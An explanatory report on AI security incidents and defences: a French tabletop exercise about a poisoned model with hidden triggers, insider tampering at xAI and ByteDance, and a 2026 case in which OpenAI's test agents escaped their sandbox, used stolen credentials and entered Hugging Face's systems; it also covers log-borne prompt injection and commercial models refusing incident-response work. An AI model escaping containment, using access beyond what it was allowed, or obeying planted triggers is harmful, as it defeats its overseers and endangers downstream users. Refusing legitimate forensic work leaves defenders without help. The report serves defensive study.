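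ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, the facilitators' script, sets out a story that takes place over six fictional days. Researchers find a flaw in Alfred, an open-source office assistant made by NeuralForge. Attackers can make Alfred reveal confidential data by hiding instructions in text it reads. They steal documents from a trading firm, demand money and publish some of what they took.

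Journalists then notice that an airport is also a NeuralForge customer. The airport replies that it doesn't use the open-source model, only proprietary ones that analyse its security camera footage. On the sixth day, the camera system starts raising an unusual number of false alarms. It then falsely reports armed people and automatically orders an evacuation. When the airport's security staff check the recordings, they see people holding up strange symbols shortly before the evacuation.

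In the final update, the supplier announces that it has traced both incidents to a poisoned training dataset. A particular sequence of text, hidden in phishing emails, triggered the planted behaviour in Alfred, and the symbol triggered the camera model's. An attacker, supposedly backed by a state, had broken into the supplier's systems to poison the camera model and later hired people to hold up the symbol at the airport.

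The players learned this at 4.40 pm, in an exercise that had begun at 2.30. Until then they had been dealing with what looked like a software flaw, a data leak and a malfunctioning camera system. The delay was realistic, since responders often don't know the cause at first, but it left little time to practise responding to a compromised model.

The questions put to the players reflect this. During the data leak, the facilitators asked what would alert the players to an attack, what they would do first and how they would assess the effect on important customers. After the evacuation, the facilitators asked how the players would isolate the camera system. Once the poisoning came to light, they asked about making future training more secure. They did not ask the players to choose a version to restore, or to work out when the tampering happened and which past decisions to recheck.

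### What the participants recommended

ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, a summary of the players' answers, gives practical advice for the first hours. Players widely agreed on disconnecting a compromised system from the internet but leaving it powered on, so that investigators could still collect evidence from it. They wanted data scientists to join the investigation, partly because it can be hard to tell an attack on an AI system from a malfunction.

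The players also discussed why suppliers can't always fix a model with a simple update. A customer may have fine-tuned its own copy, and a new version from the supplier could interfere with that work. They suggested stronger filters around the model, a temporary replacement or small adjustments to the weights, with instructions for adding these to customised copies. They recognised that it is harder to warn customers and repair the model without knowing the exact trigger. A filter is the weakest of their suggestions in that situation, because it may miss the input it needs to block.

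Another suggestion was "controlled downgrading", in which a critical AI system loses some of its functions while essential operations continue. ANSSI's report recommends preparing manual procedures for this and limiting automatic decisions in critical settings. Either precaution would have helped the fictional airport. If a guard had been required to check the camera footage before anyone ordered an evacuation, the false alarm would probably not have led to one, even with the backdoor still in the model.

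ANSSI's summary is inconsistent about how much crisis management has to change. One passage calls for a significant overhaul, while the conclusion to the same question recommends adding AI to existing plans. The conclusion seems closer to the truth, because preserving evidence, informing customers and keeping essential services running are familiar tasks. For most security teams, the new tasks are finding a clean checkpoint and deciding which of the model's past outputs to distrust.

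The exercise produced opinions, and ANSSI's report gives no scores or response times. The report is useful as expert advice, but it doesn't show whether any of the participating organisations could follow that advice. The scenario also made the tampering easier to notice and investigate, because unnecessary evacuations attract attention and the cameras had recorded the trigger. If the symbol had instead made the system ignore whoever was holding it, there would have been no alarm and perhaps no investigation.

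ANSSI has published the exercise materials in English for anyone to use. A company could adapt them by revealing the poisoning in the first half hour and giving the players a release history like the January-to-February example. The players would then have to decide what to restore, whom to tell and which outputs to check. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises together with technical drills that measure response times. Such a drill could time engineers as they confirm the hash of the model in service, restore an older version in a test system and list every customer with a copy.

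The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024 and drew on them for a playbook published in January 2025. The playbook mainly covers how companies can voluntarily share information on AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the government and one another. It is a better guide to whom to contact than the French material, which is more useful for rehearsing decisions inside a company.

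### Proposals for government-led attacks

Staff can't learn from a tabletop exercise whether an attacker could get poison past a developer's defences. Two US think tanks have proposed government-funded exercises to test this. Both proposals draw on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US exercise held in 1997. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The poor results led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command.

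The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office. The defence and commerce secretaries would choose the office's director. Red teams would test how well leading AI companies protect their training data and models, while blue teams would assess the available defences and look for gaps. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and spend about 80% of its money on outside contractors. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions.

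Scanners can find some of the simpler backdoors of this kind, and limits on permissions reduce the damage from others, so IFP's claim that there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating them is too strong. IFP would judge its pilot partly by how effective the poisoning was. The pilot should also measure how often the defenders found the poisoning and how often they raised a false alarm about a clean model.

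Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate the cost of their proposal. They would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. From the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or those the government designates as critical infrastructure. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems. Private specialists would then receive various levels of access and try to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne divide the work this way because few people are expert in both kinds of attack.

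The specialists would attack copies of the training systems, since poisoning a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each round. This should help a developer learn how strict its controls must be to stop the attacks. Banerjee and Aarne admit that using copies makes the exercise less realistic. They are also unsure how to rehearse poisoning pre-training data, because the backdoor would have to survive all later stages of training. Training a small model from start to finish would be an affordable first attempt, though the result might not hold for a large one.

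Banerjee and Aarne would keep the results classified and share only anonymous lessons among the participating companies. Publishing the details could help attackers, so some secrecy is sensible. But a bank choosing between two developers would not learn that one of them had failed to notice the poisoning. The government could publish the names of the companies that had completed an exercise and fixed the problems it exposed, without describing those problems.

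## Insiders who changed a live system or a training run: xAI and ByteDance

Whoever altered xAI's chatbot in May 2025 and the intern who disrupted model training at ByteDance in 2024 apparently already had the access they needed, whereas the red teams in those proposed exercises would first have to break in. There is no evidence that either planted a hidden trigger, but both cases give some idea of how quickly a company notices a change made by someone it trusts.

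### Grok's answers about baseball

xAI runs a version of Grok that replies publicly to posts on X, the social network. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. In Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a question about another player's salary drew an explanation of white genocide and of a South African anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

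xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted an explanation late on 15 May. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3.15 am Pacific time on the 14th, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

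xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on each change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers round the clock for problems that automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what happened to the personnel involved.

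Outsiders could confirm only part of this account. The replies were public, and their sudden start and stop fits a changed prompt, which a company can restore in minutes. But nobody outside xAI could check who made the change, whether a manager had asked for it or how it got past review. Those questions matter because Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had often made similar claims about South Africa. A company embarrassed by a change it had approved would have a reason to call it unauthorised, though there is no evidence that this happened.

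Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the same prompt change was responsible. If it was, the change affected Grok's answers on more than one topic.

### Whether the remedies held

xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then the company's head of engineering, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. Users could read the offending sentence for themselves, so this case rests on firmer evidence than the one in May, although they still had only Babuschkin's word for how it got there.

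The May remedies faced their first serious test on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI later blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the bot. The update had restored outdated directions to mirror the tone of users' posts and not to worry about offending people. xAI said the fault lasted 16 hours, which is a poor result for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring, particularly as the posts were public.

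Publishing the prompts did not prevent the episode either. Two days earlier, xAI had added a line to the prompt it published on GitHub, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 8 July but attributed the main problem to the other code. Outsiders could see xAI add and delete the line, but they couldn't test that explanation, because they have no way to confirm that the live system uses the published prompt or that nothing else adds instructions to it.

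xAI didn't blame a rogue employee in July, so the episode says little about whether its new approval checks worked. It does count against the other two remedies, which xAI had offered as ways of catching a bad prompt that got through.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. According to rumours on Chinese social media, the damage involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and losses of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated but gave no figure of its own for the loss. It said the incident had not affected its online services or other commercial projects (TechNode, 2024). It also said the intern belonged to the commercialisation technology team and had never worked with its AI Lab.

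The company gave its staff more details in an internal notice on 5 November, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site. It accused the intern of writing and altering code to attack his team's training tasks in June and July 2024, and said he did so because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources.

The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his own account on a podcast in October 2026, by which time he had founded an AI company. He said he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs because that intern had been stopping other people's. He denied that this was poisoning. A group of former colleagues responded with a long document, which three of them signed. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two accounts.

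| Account | How long it lasted | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's notice | June and July 2024 | Training tasks in the team's research |
| Tian | About ten days, with about five stoppages | One intern's programs |
| Former colleagues | Four months, ending on 30 July 2024 | An image project with up to 100 processors, then Goku, a large video project |

No independent investigator has published a finding on which side is right. The colleagues have detailed records and say they will take responsibility for their accuracy, but their own work suffered. Tian has just raised nearly $30 million from investors, which gives him an interest in a small number. His explanations of his motive are also hard to reconcile. On the podcast he denied fighting over computing power, but IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying an interview with Bloomberg, reports that he stopped the other program to free up capacity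 for other researchers.

The colleagues say Goku's training failed intermittently between May and July, and that the fault was very hard to diagnose. In a job spread over many processors, an error on a few machines can come from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The team reran jobs, read logs and tried to reproduce the failures on other machines. When a run recovered after a fix, they couldn't tell whether the fix was the reason. They say Tian sat in on the debugging meetings.

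The investigation began on 30 July, when someone happened to find altered code on one machine, in the part of PyTorch (a standard library for training models) that loads data. The machine's login records showed only its owner and Tian, which narrowed the investigation to Tian. The next day, the colleagues say, the team found a large amount of suspicious code in his personal directory, including files that affected how training sampled its data and handled gradients, the calculations that determine how the weights change.

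The colleagues also allege that the image model Tian gave the team to try, supposedly one he was developing, was really PixArt, an existing open model. They say he had the system add "City" to every prompt so that nobody could match its pictures with PixArt's. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded when 凤凰网 published the claim. If the claim is true, specialists who could only query the model accepted a substitute that a hash of the deployed file would have exposed.

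### The court case

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing in November 2024 for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A claim of that size against an intern is unusual in China, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). An unnamed ByteDance insider told 凤凰网 that the company had at first left the matter to Tian's university, but sued because Tian kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern.

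The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan. It rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. Reports add that he forfeited his internship pay, but Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus some legal costs, so these may be the same money. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. The first ruling doesn't confirm Tian's estimate of ten days or establish what the interference cost.

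### Noticing a change

Grok's users exposed the prompt change because it was crude. It affected answers on unrelated subjects, and Grok gave those answers in public, where users could compare them. Customers of a private coding assistant see only their own conversations, so each might have dismissed a strange answer as an ordinary mistake.

The ByteDance interference made work fail, so the team looked for a cause, although they spent weeks or months treating it as a technical fault. If a poisoned model trains smoothly, nobody has a reason to inspect the data loader.

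A change that waits for a rare trigger could last far longer than either. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, and one in 1,000 people who get a bad answer reports it. If a change spoils 1% of answers, the company receives about 100 reports a day. If it spoils one answer in a million, there are ten bad answers a day, and the first report takes about 100 days on average. Customer support would probably treat that single report as a one-off error.

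The changes lasted hours at xAI and months at ByteDance, but these durations don't show how long a well-hidden change lasts. People know about both cases because the changes caused visible trouble, and any insider whose changes did not is missing from the record.

### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, one employee writes a change, another reviews it, and the deployment software blocks the change until the second employee approves it. xAI had a review process but seems to have lacked this block. Some route to the live prompt bypassed the review, and the company hasn't said which. Many companies keep an emergency route so that an engineer can fix an outage at night. This is reasonable as long as using it immediately alerts a colleague and the change expires unless somebody approves it in the morning.

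At ByteDance, reviewers of the project's code would probably have missed the altered data loader, because it was in a library installed on one machine and not in the code the team was writing. Approval therefore has to cover the whole software environment. A company can build that environment centrally, have a second person approve it, and check that its hash matches the approved one before each training job starts.

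Fine-tuning data is harder to review than a system prompt. A sentence in a system prompt is short enough to debate, although xAI's July line shows that a company can badly misjudge even that. An insider could submit a batch of 60,000 fine-tuning conversations as "better examples of login code for banks", which might be a fair description of all but a few hundred. The reviewer would read a sample, find it useful and approve the batch. If the insider used a method like Phantom Transfer, even a reviewer who read every conversation might find nothing wrong.

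Approval also fails if the author and reviewer of a change are working together. Suppose 200 engineers can approve changes and two of them are accomplices. They succeed every time if authors choose their own reviewers, but have only a 1 in 199 chance if software picks the reviewer at random. They could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the change until the software picked the accomplice, so it should assign resubmitted changes to the same reviewer and flag repeated withdrawals.

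### Logs and separate duties

A useful log records who changed what, when, and with whose approval, and the people it covers can't edit it. At ByteDance, the login records were decisive once somebody had a reason to read them, but they had no effect on the interference before then. A log also identifies only an account, which may be stolen, and records an action without the reason for it. If a reviewer approved poisoned data, the entry looks like any other approval.

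Software can monitor some logs continuously, and could have alerted the owner of the ByteDance machine when someone else logged in, though on a shared cluster such alerts may be too common to be useful. An alert for any edit to an installed library would be rarer and more useful. 凤凰网 concludes more generally that teams sharing code and computers can't rely on mutual trust to limit access, carry out audits and trace faults.

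Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one person controls all of it. The employee who collects training data doesn't approve it, the one who trains the model doesn't release it, and a different team keeps the logs. The ByteDance case also supports bringing in an investigator from outside the training team. If the colleagues' account is right, Tian could hear what the team suspected and influence where it looked next.

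Separating duties takes time, and small research groups will resist it. It also works less well when people keep permissions they no longer need. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer at another Beijing company. His department had moved to new servers and told staff they would lose the right to use the old ones, but his password still worked a month later. Prosecutors said he wanted space for an outside acquaintance's model, so he used full administrator rights to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours and erased 89 terabytes before anyone stopped it. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. Cancelling his old account on the day of the move would have prevented the deletion.

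Dividing work among employees does little to stop poisoned data, because each later employee may do an honest job and still pass it on. An insider may not even need to touch the company's systems. Someone who knows which websites the developer collects and how its filters work could post poisoned documents on the public web, leaving no change request for a colleague to refuse and no entry in the company's logs. The developer would have to search the data for the poison, as it would with an outsider's attack, but it can make an insider's attack harder by limiting how many employees know the details of its filters.

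## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder at a company that hosts models could tamper with many developers' work at once. Hugging Face stores weights that other organisations download and run, often automatically. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems, where they looked for the answers to the test. Nobody has reported that the agents altered a public model. But Hugging Face made a weaker claim about its models than about its own software, and some later accounts omit this difference.

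An intruder who can change stored files could swap a model's weights, and one who holds a publisher's credentials could upload a new version under the publisher's name. To show how such a change could spread, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who re-creates a publisher's deleted Hugging Face account and uploads a compromised model under the old name. Any program that requests the model by name may then install the attacker's version without its developers noticing. The July agents had a more direct opportunity, because one of them, according to OpenAI, found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the site.

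### When it began

The dates below combine the two companies' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face could recover from the logs |
| 10 July | An agent finds the 14 user credentials |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
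| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert on OpenAI's own systems starts its investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report |

The start dates differ mainly because they refer to different events. Hugging Face counts from the first recovered agent action, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still working on other companies' systems. They did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. Time zones may explain some of the one-day gap between the companies' dates, since 02:28 UTC on 9 July was still the evening of 8 July in California.

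Agents had also been active on the site well before July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story from September, reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, traced activity back to 13 May. He found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that this led to a breach. OpenAI reports that on 26 May agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository on the site, and says it has no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion. A user checking for altered models should still start from 13 May, because an agent with a publisher's credentials could change that publisher's models without breaking into Hugging Face.

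OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the server that supplied software packages to the test environment. OpenAI took that server offline, added restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the package service on 8 July.

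### Containing the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the attack. The system sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. But according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the system did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. The agents did much of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

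Hugging Face's engineers closed the flaws in the data-processing system that had let the agents in, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the compromised machines. Rebuilding was safer than deleting the programs the agents had left, because some of those programs could restart themselves. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services firm noze, reports that these programs were running on eleven machines.

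Hugging Face also cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. According to noze, the agents had obtained a key for signing identity tokens and could use it to make valid new credentials, so cancelling only the stolen credentials would have left them a way back in.

Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, and promised to contact affected customers directly. It published this statement three days after cutting off the agents, before it had finished checking whether they had reached customers' data, so the statement was provisional. Early notice was still more useful to users than a complete account would have been weeks later.

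OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so each company held part of the explanation.

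OpenAI then had to find every running copy of the research model that had driven most of the attack. By 23 July its staff had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint and shut that down too. OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the research model. There is no suggestion that anyone had tampered with the research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent, and attributes the intrusion to the model's attempts to solve the evaluation. A developer that discovered a backdoor in a model would have the same difficulty finding every copy of it and every model derived from it.

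### "No evidence" for models, "verified clean" for software

In its July disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also wrote that its container images (software bundles ready to run on a server) and published packages were "verified clean". The first claim depends on how thoroughly the company searched and whether tampering would have left a trace. The second implies that the company compared the software with something it trusted.

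The technical report of 27 July explains the second claim. According to noze, the images and packages matched their expected hashes, and a review of the source code found no unauthorised changes. Hugging Face can know the expected hashes because it produces this software itself.

The report reached a firmer conclusion about models than the disclosure had. According to its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five datasets that appeared to contain test challenges and solutions, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". The summary doesn't explain how Hugging Face established this for models. The account by noze describes the checks on software in some detail but doesn't mention comparing models with independent hashes or reviewing their revision histories. Hugging Face may have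 done both, but its public claim about models has less stated evidence behind it than its claim about software.

Checking models is harder because other people upload them. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository that records successive versions. It could recompute the hash of every stored file and compare it with the recorded hash, which would expose any file that someone had changed without updating the record. But an intruder with enough access might change both, so the strongest comparison would use hashes kept elsewhere, such as on the publisher's own computers.

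Even that comparison would miss a new version uploaded with stolen credentials if the checker accepted the latest record as correct, because the upload would look like an ordinary update from the publisher. Hugging Face could deal with this by listing every change to a public model since 13 May, picking out those made with exposed credentials or from unfamiliar addresses, and asking the publishers whether they made them. Most models probably didn't change in those two months, which would make the list much shorter.

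Other writers dropped the distinction. For example, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* changed "no evidence of tampering" to a statement that no public models had been tampered with. A buyer who read only that account might reasonably have skipped its own checks.

### What the logs could rule out

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, a final count that updated the "more than 17,000 events" in its first disclosure. Most of the evidence came from the agents' logs, which staff retrieved from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Staff matched these logs against the company's records, including those from its data-processing machines. This evidence was unusually good because investigators rarely get an intruder's own record of what it did.

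The figure covers only the actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover", and there is no published estimate of how many are missing. If it recovered 99% of them, about 180 would still be missing, and replacing a model file might take only a few. Upload records on Hugging Face's own servers would be better evidence of whether a model file was replaced, because they would cover any change made through the normal route from any machine. They would not necessarily cover a change made directly to the storage.

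An organisation may also be unable to read the logs it has. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple text search recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually found. Anyone who searched the undecoded logs for signs of tampering could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that there had been none.

According to noze's summary, the source-code review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private Hugging Face repository, proposed a change to the code and set off an automated build process. The proposal was closed and the branch deleted, with nothing merged or released. The accounts are compatible if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorised change remained. However, a review of what remains can't establish everything that happened. For a public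 model, this matters because someone may have downloaded an altered version before the original was restored.

The best reason to believe that the agents left public models alone is that altering them would not have helped with the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, as saying that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was only a simulation. But the agents did tamper with software when it served their purpose. Inside OpenAI, one agent made a package server store an image the agent controlled under the name of a trusted image, to try to get its test target to run it. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any other workload had used the image.

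Tampering with public models therefore seems unlikely, though Hugging Face has not published enough to rule it out. No independent forensic firm had publicly confirmed Hugging Face's findings when noze wrote its summary. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own investigation, and METR and Redwood Research to assess how the agents behaved, but none of that work was an audit of the models stored on Hugging Face.

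### Commercial models refuse the evidence

Reading thousands of log entries by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face's investigators used AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to commercial models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

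Forlini reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Refusals like these were a known drawback of Anthropic's design. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's 30 June statement that it had deliberately set Fable 5's safety classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. That may be the right setting for the general public, but it was a serious problem for a company in the middle of an attack.

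The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI had assessed for hijacking and jailbreaking, and ran a compressed version on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the logs, and the live credentials in them, inside the company. A bank investigating its coding assistant would have a similar reason to keep customers' code away from an outside provider.

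OpenAI has since brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Such programmes may prevent some refusals, but a company has to join before it needs the help. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, argues that only a model the company has already tested counts as a fallback. This seems right for any company that might have to investigate an attack, because a provider can be slow to approve an exception or have an outage during the incident.

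### Vetting the investigator's model

The investigator's model also needs checking, because it reads text that an attacker wrote. Instructions hidden in a log can hijack it. If the model has a backdoor, the attacker could put the trigger in the log and make it skip the entries that matter. CAISI's favourable finding on GLM-5.2 is relevant to hijacking but not to backdoors.

A company should download its chosen model well before an incident, record the hash and keep the file offline. Otherwise responders might have to fetch the model from the platform they are investigating. Hugging Face used an Nvidia build of GLM, so the hash to record would be that of Nvidia's file, not that of the original from Z.ai, GLM's developer. During an investigation, the model should have read-only copies of the logs and no connection to the internet, so that a hijacked model could do little beyond giving wrong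 answers.

Staff can measure how often a model gives wrong answers by running it on logs from an old incident that people have already analysed. They should add a few harmless instructions to the logs telling the model to ignore certain entries, and check whether it obeys. They should also check whether it refuses to analyse the logs. If Hugging Face had tried this with the commercial models in June, it would probably have discovered the problem before the July intrusion.

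A second opinion from another developer's model is also useful here, partly because it reduces the chance of using a model to investigate one from the same developer. When Hugging Face began its analysis, it didn't know which developer's model was behind the attack, and an OpenAI model would have been an awkward choice.

People still need to check the results. SANS notes that the logs contained the agents' running commentary and test code that looked like malicious software, either of which could mislead a model or a tired analyst. Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. At a minute each, one person could read them all in about 105 hours, or eight people in about 13. If there is less time, reviewers could check a random 300. Finding no errors would give them 95% confidence that the model had misread fewer than about 1% of the clusters, but it could still have misread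 as many as 60 or so. Reviewers should therefore also read every cluster that involves model storage or publishers' credentials.

### What users could check

Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review their account activity. These steps protect a user's account, but someone who downloaded a model in July can't use them to check whether the file is the one its publisher intended.

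The simplest check is to compare the file's hash with that of a copy from before 13 May, if the user has one. If the hashes match, nobody altered the later file during the intrusion or the earlier probing, though both files could contain an older backdoor. If the hashes differ, the publisher may just have released an update, so the user should look at the model's revision history on Hugging Face and ask the publisher to confirm any change made since May. The user should contact the publisher at an address outside the site, because an intruder with the publisher's credentials could answer messages sent through Hugging Face.

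A user without an older copy needs a hash from somewhere other than Hugging Face, such as the developer's website or another organisation that downloaded the model earlier.

The name beside a change is poor evidence of who made it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the underlying software controls who can upload changes but doesn't verify the author's name, so an uploader can enter someone else's. A signature from the publisher's key is much better evidence, because a thief with only an access token should not be able to produce one.

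Hugging Face publishes hashes and signatures for the container images in one registry, the Dell Enterprise Hub, so companies that run those images can check them too. The suggested signature check confirms that an image came from one of Hugging Face's automated build processes. It wouldn't expose a change made before signing, though both companies' accounts indicate that the agents released no such change. A cautious customer could also compare the image with a hash it saved before July.

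For future downloads, users can request an exact revision of a model instead of the latest one, so that an altered upload would not reach their systems until someone chose to update. Few users are likely to have kept the hashes and older copies that would have helped in July, but starting to record hashes takes only a few minutes.
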